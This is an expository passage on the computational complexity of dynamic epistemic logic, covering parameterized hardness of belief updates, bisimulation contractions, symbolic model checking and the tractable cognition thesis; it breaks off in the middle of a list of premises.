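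With unrestricted event models, plan existence is undecidable, which means that no algorithm always gives the right answer. A program can use an algorithm for DBU to check all the plans with one action, then all those with two, and so on, and it will eventually find a plan if one exists. If there is none, the program may run for ever, because the models can keep growing and there is no length at which it can always rule out longer plans.

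In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) showed that planning can be undecidable even when actions don't change facts and their preconditions contain no nested belief operators. Earlier proofs had needed either preconditions of modal depth two or actions that change facts.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about dominoes with a string of 0s and 1s on each half. The task is to lay dominoes in a row, repeating any of them as needed, so that the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same string. If one domino has 0 above 01 and another has 10 above 0, laying them in that order gives 010 on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether this is possible.

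Achilleos translates each set of dominoes into a planning problem. The epistemic model contains two chains of worlds, one for the top line and one for the bottom. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a domino by lengthening both chains. In the second stage, each action removes a symbol from the end of both chains, which works only if the two symbols match. The goal is to remove both chains completely, so a plan exists exactly when the dominoes have a solution.

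With two or more agents, the proof works even under the S5 conditions. For a single agent who knows what she doesn't know, plan existence is decidable when actions don't change facts. It is also decidable for any number of agents if the preconditions and postconditions don't mention what anyone knows or believes.

Planning with public announcements is also decidable, because they can't make the model grow. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) adds an opponent to the problem, so that a controller tries to reach a goal by making announcements while the environment makes announcements of its own. The paper proves that deciding whether the controller can always succeed is PSPACE-complete. An announcement either deletes at least one world or changes nothing, so the number of announcements that change the model is at most the number of worlds at the start. Checking the result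 of any particular sequence still takes polynomial time, but the problem is hard because the controller has to plan for every possible reply.

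## Which features of a problem make checking hard

The PSPACE-completeness of DBU leaves open which features of a story make checking easier when they are small. Parameterized complexity theory studies this question by measuring running time against both the size of the input and a parameter, which is a number that describes some feature of the input.

### One small number

SAT is hard in general but easy when the formula has few variables. With p variables, there are 2^p ways to make them true or false, and checking each one takes time polynomial in the length of the formula. Ten variables require at most 1,024 checks, however long the formula is.

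A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every input of size n in at most f(k) × P(n) steps, where P is a polynomial and f is any computable function that depends only on k, however fast it grows. SAT is fixed-parameter tractable for k = p, with f(p) = 2^p. Van de Pol and colleagues note that the round-trip problem is too, if k is the number of cities inside the ring of outermost ones.

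Other problems seem to have no algorithm that runs in f(k) × P(n) time, where the exponent of n stays the same as k grows. Suppose a company wants a committee with one member from each of k departments, and every two members must get on with each other. If each department has 100 people, there are a million possible committees for three departments and 10^20 for ten. With n people per department, trying them all takes about n^k steps, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent rises with k.

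The committee problem, also called multicoloured clique, is among the hardest problems in a class called W[1]. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a translation that keeps the new parameter below a limit that depends only on the old one. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for the committee problem, and complexity theorists widely believe that none exists.

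Para-NP-hardness is stronger evidence against fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is already NP-hard when the parameter has some constant value. For example, deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ is NP-hard. The colouring problem therefore stays hard even when the number of colours, k, is small, and even an algorithm that runs in time n^k is impossible unless P = NP.

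### Seven features and 128 versions

Van de Pol and colleagues chose seven features of DBU as possible parameters. The last column gives each feature's value for the small Sally-Anne model, where the only event model is Anne's move and the question is whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

| Letter | Feature | Sally-Anne |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of agents | 2 |
| c | Length of the longest precondition | no preconditions |
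| e | Largest number of events in an event model | 2 |
| f | Length of the goal formula, the one to be checked | 2 |
| o | Modal depth of the goal formula | 1 |
| p | Number of basic facts | 2 |
| u | Number of updates | 1 |

Each subset of the seven letters gives a version of the problem. For example, eu-DBU has the parameter e + u, so it bounds these two features and lets the other five grow with the input. There are 2^7 = 128 versions, including DBU itself, which uses none of the letters.

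Bounding more features never makes the problem harder, so if eu-DBU is tractable, so are all 32 versions that bound both e and u. Bounding f also bounds o, because a formula always has more symbols than nested operators.

With these rules, van de Pol and colleagues needed only a few proofs to settle 114 versions. Bolander and Lequen wrote a program to find which of the remaining 14 were the ones whose classification would settle the most others. They classified 12 of the 14 as hard in 2020, and in 2022 they proved that the last two, acfpu and acfopu, are tractable. Their published totals are 94 hard versions and 34 tractable ones.

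One of the 94 is a mistake. Bolander and Lequen list acopu as hard, but the algorithm they use for acfpu solves it as well. The mistake matters because acopu is the one version that shows an effect of order. With this entry corrected, the frontier between hard and tractable versions is:

| Version | Result | Features left free |
|---|---|---|
| acefop | para-NP-hard | u |
| acfou | W[1]-hard | e, p |
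| afopu | W[1]-hard | c, e |
| cfopu | W[1]-hard | a, e |
| acpu | W[1]-hard | e, f, o |
| eu | tractable | a, c, f, o, p |
| acopu | tractable | e, f |
| acfpu | tractable | e (f limits o) |

These eight entries determine whether each of the 128 versions is hard or tractable. The 64 versions that don't bound u are hard, because acefop, which bounds everything else, is hard. The 32 versions that bound both u and e are tractable. Of the 32 that bound u but not e, the 28 that leave out a, c or p are hard, because cfopu, afopu and acfou are hard. The other four are acpu, which is hard, and acfpu, acopu and acfopu, which are tractable. The corrected totals are 93 hard versions and 35 tractable ones, and every tractable version bounds u.

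This classification is the same whether models have one designated world (single-pointed) or several (multi-pointed). Bolander and Lequen turn any multi-pointed problem into a single-pointed one by adding an agent, a basic fact and a few symbols, which raises the sum of the seven parameters by at most 13.

### Checking constraints one update at a time

The coin story reduces SAT to checking whether any pattern that Blair considers possible meets a list of constraints. This reduction also works with Blair as the only agent, but its goal formula contains all the constraints, so the formula grows with the list. Van de Pol and colleagues keep the formula short by moving the constraints into further updates.

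They add one basic fact, which can be called the flag. It is false at first. The update for the first constraint makes the flag true in every world where that constraint holds. Each later update makes it false in every world where its own constraint fails. Take two coins and two constraints, "at least one coin shows heads" and "at least one coin shows tails":

| Pattern | Flag after the first constraint | Flag after the second |
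|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | true | false |
| heads, tails | true | true |
| tails, heads | true | true |
| tails, tails | false | false |

After the last update, the flag is true exactly where the pattern meets every constraint. The goal formula, "Blair considers it possible that the flag is true", is true here because two patterns meet both constraints.

With m coins and l constraints, this takes m + l updates and m + 1 basic facts. The other parameters stay constant. There is one agent, each event model needs only two events, and the goal formula has a fixed length and a modal depth of one. The preconditions can be kept short because SAT remains NP-hard when each constraint mentions at most three variables. The version acefo, which leaves only p and u free, is therefore para-NP-hard.

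The construction depends on events that change facts, and the one-agent case that de Haan and van de Pol showed to be in P has no such events.

### Other ways to represent a choice

If p is bounded too, a hardness proof can't use a separate basic fact for each variable, so it has to represent the variables by something else that can grow. Proofs for versions that bound u also need something else that can grow. They translate problems like choosing a committee, using one update to pick each department's member and a separate event for each candidate. A few updates then produce every possible committee, but e grows with the number of candidates.

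| What represents a candidate | What grows besides e | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| A basic fact | p | acfou |
| An agent | a | cfopu |
| A position in a chain of worlds, with preconditions that refer to it | c | afopu |
| A position in a chain of worlds, with a goal formula that refers to it | f and o | acpu |

Van de Pol and colleagues' proof for acfou translates the committee problem directly. After k updates, each world represents one committee, and the basic facts true in that world show who its members are. One more update for each pair of departments then records whether their members on the committee get on. With three departments, three updates choose the members and three check the pairs. The goal formula is true if some world records that all three pairs get on. Both u and the length of this formula depend only on k.

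In the proof for cfopu, Bolander and Lequen use one agent per variable. Each possible choice of truth values is represented by a star-shaped group of worlds, where agent i's link from the centre to an outer world means that variable i is false. Making the variable true removes the link. One last update checks all the constraints and attaches a "failure" world to the centre for each one that fails. The goal formula can stay short because it only has to express that some centre has no failure world attached.

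The third and fourth rows need only a few agents and basic facts, because a chain can be as long as necessary. The links alternate between two agents, so a formula of the form "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 considers it possible that..." can follow the chain. Reaching position i takes about i nested operators, so a formula that reaches a distant position must be deeply nested, whether it is a precondition or the goal.

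Bolander and Lequen's proofs for cfopu and acpu need a repair because they start from a fixed-parameter tractable problem, a form of SAT in which each constraint mentions two variables and at most k variables may be true. An algorithm can begin with every variable false and make one true only when a constraint requires it. At worst, it has to try both variables in a constraint, at most k times in succession, which gives about 2^k cases. Van de Pol and colleagues use the W[1]-complete version, which requires exactly k true variables. Both proofs can be repaired by starting from the committee problem instead, because each update then chooses from a different department and can't choose the same candidate twice.

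The chains also need repeating labels, such as 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. In an S5 model, every world is possible from itself, so without labels a formula meant to reach the second position could stop at the first. The labels need only three extra basic facts, so p stays constant.

### Simulating a computer

The version acefop bounds everything except the number of updates. Bolander and Lequen prove that it is hard by using the updates to run a nondeterministic Turing machine. This simple model of a computer has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Several rules may apply at a given step, and the machine accepts its input if at least one sequence of choices between them leads to an accepting state. Some fixed machine of this kind solves an NP-hard problem in a polynomial number of steps.

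Each stage of the computation becomes a chain of worlds, with one world per cell:

- Basic facts give the symbol in each cell. The cell under the head also has a fact for the machine's current state.
- The links alternate between agents i and j. Another fact at the head records which agent's link leads to the right, so that an event can tell right from left.
- A third agent can't tell apart any worlds that either i or j can't tell apart. A fourth can't tell any two worlds apart, so that the goal formula can refer to every chain at once.

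For a rule that moves the head to the right, the event model has four events. The first copies the cells that don't change. The second writes the new symbol in the old cell and removes the head from it. The third puts the head on the next cell, and the fourth creates a blank cell if the tape has ended. If the rule doesn't apply to a chain, none of the preconditions hold there and the rule produces nothing.

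A single event model contains such events for all the rules. Applying it once replaces each chain with all the chains that one step of the machine could produce. After n updates, the model contains every stage the machine could have reached in exactly n steps, and any accepting states from earlier steps. A separate designated world survives each update, so the model never becomes empty. The goal formula is true exactly when the fourth agent considers an accepting state possible.

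The machine is fixed, so its rules and symbols don't depend on the input. There are always four agents, and c, e, f, o and p are constant too. A longer input only makes the first chain longer and requires more updates. This proof covers all 64 versions that leave u free, including three for which van de Pol and colleagues had separate proofs.

The proof works with short preconditions because the machine only changes cells near its head, and with unlimited updates it can reach a distant cell one step at a time. The variables in the committee proofs, by contrast, need deep formulas to reach distant positions.

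### Limiting events and updates together

Van de Pol and colleagues' only tractability result is for the case where e, the maximum number of events in an update, and u, the number of updates, are both small. The algorithm builds the final model and labels it. Since the updates multiply the number of worlds by at most e^u, this takes at most e^u × P(n) steps, where P is a polynomial and n is the size of the input.

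Bounding only e is not enough, as the thirty coin tosses show. Bounding only u is not enough either, but it helps more. An event model can't have more events than the input size n, so the updates multiply the number of worlds by at most n^u, which is polynomial in n for any fixed u. But the exponent rises with each update, as it does with each department in the committee problem. If u is unbounded, even this kind of algorithm is impossible unless P = NP.

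Combining the updates into one doesn't avoid the growth. Any sequence of u event models with e events each is equivalent to a single event model, but that model may need e^u events. As van de Pol and colleagues point out, the final epistemic model can be just as large as with separate updates.

### What bounding the order achieves

Bounding only o, the modal depth of the goal formula, leaves DBU hard. The goal formulas in the one-agent proof and the Turing machine proof both have a modal depth of one. Questions of the form "Does Blair consider this possible?", which involve no beliefs about beliefs, are therefore enough for NP-hardness.

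The result for eu does not depend on order either. Adding o to e and u gives another tractable version, but e and u were sufficient without it. Van de Pol and colleagues reported finding no evidence that higher-order thinking is a source of intractability, but noted that order might still matter in combination with at least three or four other features, depending on how the open versions turned out.

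Bounding o, the modal depth of the goal formula, does matter in one such combination. The version acpu is hard, but acopu, which adds a bound on o, is tractable. Bolander and Lequen classified acopu as hard because they counted the goal formula's modal depth in their chain proof as constant. The formula actually needs m nested operators to reach the m-th variable, so its depth grows with the number of variables. The proof therefore applies to acpu, where o is unbounded, but not to acopu.

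Their algorithm for acfpu shows that acopu is tractable. After each update, it merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas up to a certain depth. The size of the merged models depends on a, c, o, p and u. The length of the goal formula affects only the final check, which takes time proportional to that length. So f need not be bounded, except as a way of bounding o. Bolander and Lequen's remarks on a depth-limited form of DBU imply the same, since the algorithm they describe there is fast for goal formulas of any length.

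The algorithm also shows why bounding the order helps only when these other parameters are bounded too. The modal depth o measures only the nesting in the question. Preconditions can also contain nested beliefs, and each of the u updates can add up to c levels, so the algorithm may have to distinguish worlds to depth o + uc. Bounding o therefore helps little if c or u is unbounded. Even at a fixed depth, the number of distinguishable worlds has no limit unless the numbers of agents and basic facts are both limited.

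Of the 64 versions of the problem that don't bound the formula's modal depth (how deeply it nests beliefs about beliefs), 47 are hard. Adding that bound makes only one of the 47 tractable, and that version already bounds the number of agents, the size of the preconditions, the number of propositional variables and the number of updates. The other 46 remain hard.

### Counting the features of a story

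To apply the frontier to a kind of story, a modeller works out the seven values, sees which stay small as the stories get longer, and looks for a tractable version of the problem that bounds only those. For example, in the story of the two generals and their messenger, the goal formula is that one general knows that the other knows, and so on, that general i attacks at dawn, with one level of knowledge for each delivered message. The last column is for a changed story in which the enemy could capture the messenger at any of 1,000 places. Each place has its own event, and neither general can tell these events apart.

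| Feature | 3 messages | 30 messages | 3 messages, 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 1,001 |
| f | 4 | 31 | 4 |
| o | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| p | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| u | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Most worlds possible, 2 × e^u | 16 | 2,147,483,648 | 2,006,006,002 |
| Actual worlds at the end | 5 | 32 | 2,001,001,001 |

With three messages and two events each, the bound for eu is small enough to show that checking is easy. As the number of messages grows, u grows with it, and every tractable version requires a bound on u, so the frontier doesn't guarantee that the problem in the second column is easy. It is still easy, because each message adds only one world, but none of the seven features measures this. A hardness result for a version doesn't mean that every story within its bounds is hard.

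In the third column, the number of events grows with the number of places, so the version eu no longer helps, and the model does reach two billion worlds. The version acopu applies because a, c, o, p and u stay the same. Worlds that differ only in where the enemy caught the messenger have the same facts and look the same to both generals. Merging them after each message leaves three worlds, then four, then five, and the computation never has to hold more than 4,001 worlds at once.

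## Keeping the models small enough to check

In the story with 1,000 places of capture, an algorithm can merge worlds that differ only in where the enemy caught the messenger, because the same formulas are true in all of them. Two worlds with the same facts can't always be merged, because agents may know different things in them. For example, if Blair isn't sure whether Ayla looked at the coin, the model needs separate worlds for Ayla knowing how it landed and not knowing.

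Logicians call two worlds bisimilar if some list of pairs of worlds contains them and every pair (v, v′) on the list meets three conditions:

- **Facts.** The same basic facts are true in v and v′.
- **Forth.** For every world that an agent considers possible from v, she considers some world possible from v′ such that these two worlds are also a pair on the list.
- **Back.** The same holds with v and v′ exchanged.

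In finite models, two worlds are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. Merging all bisimilar worlds gives the bisimulation contraction, the smallest model that agrees with the original on every formula. Often this doesn't make the model any smaller. After the thirty coin tosses, for example, each of the billion worlds has different facts, so no two are bisimilar. To merge more worlds, an algorithm has to give up agreement with the original model on some formulas, and the natural choice is those that nest modal operators more deeply than anyone will ask about.

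### Merging to a limited depth

Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if the same facts hold in both. For k above zero, they are k-bisimilar if the same facts hold in both and, for each agent, every world she considers possible from either one is (k − 1)-bisimilar to some world she considers possible from the other. Worlds that are k-bisimilar satisfy the same formulas up to modal depth k, and merging them gives the k-bisimulation contraction.

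An algorithm called partition refinement finds the worlds to merge. It starts by putting worlds with the same facts into one block. At each step it splits any block whose worlds differ in which agents have links to which blocks. After k steps, two worlds share a block exactly when they are k-bisimilar. Bolander and Lequen run it on the two generals' model after four delivered messages, which is this chain:

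```
w1 –j– w2 –i– w3 –j– w4 –i– w5 –j– w6
```

General i attacks at dawn in every world except w6, and the messenger is at a camp only in w1, the actual world.

| Steps | Blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {w1} {w2, w3, w4, w5} {w6} | 3 |
| 1 | {w1} {w2} {w3, w4} {w5} {w6} | 5 |
| 2 | {w1} {w2} {w3} {w4} {w5} {w6} | 6 |

In the first step, w2 leaves the large block because general j links it to w1, and w5 leaves because j links it to w6. All links from w3 and w4 stay inside the large block, so these two remain together. The second step separates them because i links w3 to w2 and w4 to w5, and w2 and w5 are now in different blocks.

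In a longer chain, more of the middle stays merged. Contracting to depth k leaves at most 2k + 3 worlds, so a first-order question needs five worlds even after thirty messages, when the full chain has 32. (Bolander and Lequen put the limit at 2k + 1, which is too low by two, as their own example with five blocks at depth one shows.)

The contracted model is reliable only up to depth k. In the five-world version, general i can't tell the merged world from w2 or from w5, but he can tell w2 from w5. His accessibility relation is therefore no longer transitive, so he can know something without knowing that he knows it. The formula K_j K_i K_i K_j d, where d stands for "i attacks at dawn", is true in the original chain and false in the contracted one. First-order questions have the same answers in both models.

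### How deep the merging has to go

If the goal formula has modal depth o, contracting to depth o after every update is not enough when an event's precondition is more deeply nested than the goal. Suppose an event can occur only if Ayla knows that Blair knows heads. Two worlds may agree on every formula of modal depth 1 but differ on this one, and merging them would let the event happen in both or in neither.

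Bolander and Lequen proved that if two models agree on all formulas up to depth k, they still agree up to depth k − n after both are updated with an event model whose preconditions have depth at most n. This holds when n is no greater than k and the actual event can occur in both models. The truth of a formula of depth k − n depends only on worlds within k − n steps of the designated world, and at that distance the original models still agree up to depth n, so they agree on every precondition.

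A precondition's nesting depth can't exceed its length, so if the longest precondition has length c, each of the u updates uses up at most c levels. Contracting the model to depth o + uc after every update therefore leaves at least o reliable levels at the end, and the goal formula has the same truth value as in the full model. For a first-order question with three updates and preconditions of length two, the depth is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The generals' preconditions contain only facts, which have depth zero, so depth o is enough however many messages they send.

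Bolander and Lequen used this method to prove that acfpu, one of the versions on the tractability frontier, is tractable. If the current model has m worlds and the input has size n, an update produces at most m × n worlds, since no event model has more than n events. Contracting the result takes time quadratic in its size. The first model has at most n worlds, and the number of worlds in each contracted model is bounded by a function of o + uc, the number of agents a and the number of basic facts p. Bounding f also bounds o, so the five parameters together keep every contracted model below a fixed size. The number of events per update can grow freely because a large update enlarges the model only until the next contraction.

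The fixed size can be enormous. With p facts there are at most 2^p blocks at depth zero. If there are N blocks at one depth, a world can have links to them in at most 2^(aN) patterns, so the next depth has at most N × 2^(aN) blocks. For two agents and one fact:

| Depth | Most blocks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 × 2^4 = 32 |
| 2 | 32 × 2^64 = 2^69, about 5.9 × 10^20 |

These numbers are worst-case upper bounds, and typical models have far fewer blocks. The generals' story has two agents and three facts, so its bounds are 8 at depth zero and 524,288 at depth one, while the chain above has three blocks at depth zero and five at depth one. The S5 conditions also rule out most patterns. With two agents and one fact, they allow at most 8 blocks at depth one instead of 32, because each agent must consider the actual facts possible. The theorem holds however large the bounds are, but it doesn't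 guarantee that a computer will finish.

### Choosing the depth in advance

Bolander and Lequen also define a depth-limited problem, DBU(d). It takes the same input as DBU, but the algorithm contracts the model to a chosen depth d after every update, and the answer is "yes" if the goal formula is true in the final contracted model. DBU(d) and DBU always give the same answer when d is at least o + uc, but may differ when d is smaller.

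For example, the second-order chocolate task, modelled with three ordinary events, ends with three worlds, two with the chocolate in the box and one with it in the drawer. With d = 0, the algorithm merges the two box worlds, although John believes "box" in one and "drawer" in the other. The sentence "Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer" then comes out false when it should be true. With d = 1, the algorithm keeps the two worlds separate and the sentence comes out true.

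Bolander and Lequen compare such errors to those of a reasoner without theory of mind, who would normally fail even a first-order test. The comparison is loose, because DBU(0) passes the test in the Sally-Anne model. The marble is in the box in one world and in the basket in the other, so contracting the model to depth zero doesn't merge them. A limit of d guarantees right answers up to a certain depth, but answers beyond that depth may also be right. Bolander and Lequen leave open whether another definition would be better.

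DBU(d) is fixed-parameter tractable when d, a and p are all bounded. Every tractable version of DBU also has to bound the number of updates. DBU(d) does not, because each contracted model stays below a size that depends only on d, a and p. Bolander and Lequen take this as "some evidence" that the depth of the required reasoning is the real source of difficulty. This depth can reach o + uc, so it is not the same as the order of the question.

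The faster method also introduces errors. The updates that simulate a Turing machine use a fixed number of agents and facts, so for any fixed d an algorithm can solve DBU(d) on them in polynomial time. The stories built from these updates encode an NP-hard problem, so some of the answers must differ from those of DBU, unless P = NP.

### Contractions that start from the actual world

The ordinary k-contraction keeps more worlds than necessary because it merges two worlds only if they agree to depth k, regardless of their distance from the designated world. Evaluating a formula of depth k starts at the designated world, so only k − h levels are left to check at a world h steps away. Bolander and Burigana (2024), in *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions*, therefore require agreement only to depth k − h. Their rooted contraction deletes a world if another world, at least as close to the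 designated world, agrees with it to that depth, and redirects the deleted world's incoming arrows to the replacement.

For a first-order question about the generals' chain, the contraction must match the original model to depth one at w1 and depth zero at w2. The other four worlds are more than one step from w1, so they can be dropped. The rooted contraction therefore has two worlds, while the ordinary one has five. Bolander and Burigana prove that no model agreeing with the original to depth k has fewer worlds than the rooted contraction, and they give a refined version that also has the fewest possible arrows.

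The rooted contraction can be exponentially smaller than the ordinary one. One example is a branching tree of height k in which every end point has arrows to a different set of worlds. The ordinary contraction keeps all the tree's worlds separate because of these arrows, but they are too far from the root to affect whether a formula of depth k is true there. At k = 10, the ordinary contraction keeps 2,047 worlds and the rooted one keeps 11.

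More aggressive merging also makes the model less accurate above depth k. The rooted contraction of the generals' model has only two worlds, and general i attacks at dawn in both. His attack therefore becomes common knowledge, which the story rules out. Common knowledge has no finite depth, so no choice of k guarantees that merging leaves it unchanged.

Bolander and Burigana developed the method for planning, where models can keep growing as the search continues. The planner in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) takes a rooted contraction after every update. A fixed depth and a fixed set of agents and facts allow only finitely many different contracted models, so a search that contracts to that depth can't keep producing larger models.

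### Formulas instead of lists of worlds

Symbolic model checking represents all the worlds without listing them. It identifies each world with the set of basic facts that are true in it, and a Boolean formula, the state law, describes which sets are allowed. In the muddy-children puzzle with thirty children, each child has a letter that is true exactly when she is muddy. Before the father speaks, the state law is "true", which allows all 2^30 worlds. After he speaks, it is "letter 1 or letter 2 or ... or letter 30".

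*Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, 2016) introduced this representation together with a program, SMCDEL. When knowledge comes from observation, an agent's relation is just a list of the letters she observes. Each child observes every letter except her own. "She knows φ" means that φ is true for every setting of her unobserved letters that the state law allows. A public announcement adds the announced statement to the law.

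A list is not enough to represent beliefs, because they may be false. Instead, a formula about two worlds represents each agent's belief relation, with plain letters for the first world and primed letters for the second. Let b stand for "the marble is in the basket". At the end of the Sally-Anne story, Anne's relation is b ↔ b′, because she considers possible only worlds that match the actual one. Sally's is b′, because she considers possible only worlds where the marble is in the basket, wherever it actually is.

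New letters label the events in a similar way, so the 1,001 events of the messenger story with 1,000 places of capture take ten letters. Changes of fact are harder, because the old relations refer to the old facts. In *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, Gattinger (2019) solves this by copying the old value of each changed letter to a new letter. If a coin that everyone can see shows heads and somebody then tosses it, the letter for heads gets its new value from the letter that labels the event, and the copy records that heads used to be true. The program can drop the copy if the law fixes its value, as it does here. Otherwise the vocabulary keeps growing, even though nobody asks about the old values.

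SMCDEL stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts. Each node tests whether one letter is true or false and has a branch for each result, and every path ends in the formula's truth value. The diagram includes identical parts only once and omits tests that don't affect the result. After fourteen silences among the thirty muddy children, the state law is "at least fifteen are muddy". This law allows 614,429,672 worlds, but its diagram has only 240 test nodes.

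But some short formulas have huge diagrams. One example, with forty letters tested in numerical order, is the condition that letters 1 and 21 are both true, or 2 and 22, and so on up to 20 and 40. Its diagram needs about two million nodes, because the first twenty letters are all tested before any of their partners, and every combination of their values has to be kept separate. If each letter were next to its partner in the order, about forty nodes would be enough.

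### Sizes and running times

Van Benthem and colleagues found that SMCDEL solved standard puzzles much faster than earlier programs for dynamic epistemic logic. Miedema and Gattinger (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*, later used it to measure diagram sizes in three puzzles. In the dining cryptographers problem, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning which. In Sum and Product, one person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and each learns from what the other says. On a 4.8 GHz processor, the experiments took these times:

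| Puzzle | Sizes | Time for all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 5 to 40 children | about 10 seconds |
| Dining cryptographers | 3 to 13 people | about 1 minute |
| Sum and Product | sums up to a limit of 50 to 350 | about 3 hours |

Each timing covers a whole batch, with several kinds of diagram at every size, so we can't tell from it how long a single check takes. Still, the timings suggest that the number of worlds is a poor guide to difficulty. With forty children there are about a trillion worlds, while Sum and Product with a limit of 100 starts with a few thousand possible pairs of numbers. The children's law only requires counting, but the law for Sum and Product depends on which numbers have which factors.

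A diagram can also grow while the model shrinks. Announcements only remove worlds, but with thirteen cryptographers the diagram of the state law grows from 29 nodes to 53,342 after twelve announcements. Miedema and Gattinger reduced some diagrams by using variants that leave out letters that must have a particular value, whereas ordinary diagrams leave out letters that don't matter. For Sum and Product with a limit of 100, the best variant cut the initial law from 22,438 nodes to 11,279. The saving was about 8% at the end of the cryptographers' puzzle, and for the muddy children there was none over ordinary diagrams with a standard optimisation. The variants save memory, but SMCDEL takes longer to build them.

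### Whether compact input makes checking harder

A number of steps that is polynomial in a list of worlds may be exponential in a short state law. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* settles how much this matters:

| Language | Worlds listed one by one | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or belief, no updates | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| With public announcements | in P | PSPACE-complete |
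| Full language with event models | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The hardness proof is much shorter than the one for DBU. It starts from a quantified Boolean formula, uses the formula's variables as the letters and sets the state law to "true". Agent 1 observes every letter except x1, agent 2 every letter except x2, and so on. "For all x1" then becomes "agent 1 knows that", and "there is an x2 such that" becomes "agent 2 considers it possible that". The proof needs no events, because the input already contains the exponentially many worlds in compressed form. In the last row, compression does not raise the complexity class, because short sequences of events could already describe exponentially large models.

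The algorithm behind the PSPACE result saves memory by trying truth assignments to the propositional letters one at a time, which can take exponential time. SMCDEL's method is fast on many puzzles but can need exponential memory, because an announcement may turn a small decision diagram into a huge one. The paper recommends writing a scenario directly in symbolic form, because listing all the worlds first uses the memory that the symbolic form is meant to save.

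Tristan Charrier and François Schwarzentruber developed another compact form, succinct models, in which a "mental program" describes a relation. The program is a set of instructions for turning one world into another that the agent considers possible. For Blair, who can't see the coin, the program is "make heads true or make heads false". For Ayla, it is "change nothing". Similar programs describe event models. Checking the full language on this input is also PSPACE-complete, although the input can be exponentially shorter.

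Short event descriptions matter when agents may or may not be paying attention. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) includes a family of event models with 2^n events, about a million at n = 20, and replaces the lists of events with formulas. The replacement works only when every precondition is a plain list of which facts must be true and which must be false.

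Neither diagrams nor mental programs are always shorter. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* proves that for some mental programs, every equivalent diagram is exponentially larger, and conjectures that the reverse holds for some diagrams. Diagrams have better software support. The only implementation of mental programs that the paper mentions is a student project limited to public announcements. Its authors have since made it faster and plan to add it to SMCDEL.

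### Matching the method to the story

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation contraction | Every formula | Quadratic time after each update | Few worlds are bisimilar |
| k-contraction | Formulas up to depth k | The same, plus unreliable answers above depth k | Many facts or agents, or long stories with nested preconditions |
| Rooted k-contraction | Formulas up to depth k, at the designated world only | As above, with fewer worlds and more errors above depth k | The same cases, though often later |
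| Decision diagrams | Every formula | Extra letters for events and old facts | The diagram grows exponentially |
| Mental programs | Every formula | Possibly exponential time | Checking runs through too many worlds |

A symbolic representation suits the thirty coin tosses, while contraction suits the thirty messages. Contraction can't merge any of the coin worlds, but the state law that describes them is just "true". The messages produce only 32 worlds, which contraction reduces to five for a first-order question. A symbolic program would have to add letters to tell apart the message worlds that share the same facts. Even when the contracted model would be small, a single large update can make contraction impractical, because the algorithm has to build the whole updated model before merging any worlds.

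## What the complexity results say about human minds

DBU almost certainly has no algorithm that is fast on every input, yet people keep track of who knows what in everyday life. Whether this counts against DBU as an account of human theory of mind depends on the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can have only those mental capacities that their limited resources can support in a realistic amount of time. These resources are limited even if thinking involves the body and the surroundings as well as the brain.

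Theorists use the thesis to reject explanations that work only on a small scale. *Cognition and Intractability*, by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, gives the example of a customer choosing the best combination of pizza toppings. With 30 toppings there are over a billion combinations, so a brain that compared 100 of them per second would take four months. With 40 toppings it would take three and a half centuries. The problem becomes easy if the value of a pizza is the sum of the values of its toppings, because the customer can then go down the list once and take everything she likes. But she may like pineapple and olives separately and hate them together. If every pair of toppings can add or subtract value, the problem is NP-hard. A theorist can thus make an explanation tractable by restricting the inputs, but the theory may then no longer cover what people do.

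### Two definitions of "tractable"

The P-cognition thesis says that people can compute only functions that some algorithm computes in polynomial time, which is the standard definition of tractability in computer science. The psychologist Iris van Rooij proposed a more permissive version, the FPT-cognition thesis, which also allows fixed-parameter tractable functions as long as the parameters are small in real life. Both versions state only a necessary condition. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes polynomial time, but few people can do it in their heads.

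Van Rooij prefers the FPT-cognition thesis because the P-cognition thesis rejects too many models. Van de Pol and colleagues, including van Rooij, list NP-hard models of vision, reasoning, planning, language and decision-making, and note that such models often rest on years of experiments. A model may be NP-hard only because its author defined it too broadly, so that it covers inputs that people never meet or can't handle. The P-cognition thesis gives a theorist a reason to discard such a model, whereas under the FPT-cognition thesis she has reason to look for the feature that makes everyday inputs easier than the worst ones.

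A fixed-parameter algorithm runs in time f(k) × P(n), and the definition allows f(k) to be astronomical even at k = 3. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) therefore recommends judgement before calling such problems efficiently solvable. It accepts functions that grow roughly like 2^k when k is sure to be small, and observes that most known fixed-parameter algorithms have reasonable growth functions. For DBU, building the whole model meets this standard, since it multiplies the number of worlds by at most e^u, which is 1,024 for ten updates with two events each. The algorithm that merges worlds up to a certain depth does not meet it, because its bound is far worse.

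### From PSPACE to people

Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that DBU, without restrictions on its inputs, is too hard to be a plausible explanation of human cognition. Their argument has four premises:

1. DBU is PSPACE-complete.
2. No PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.
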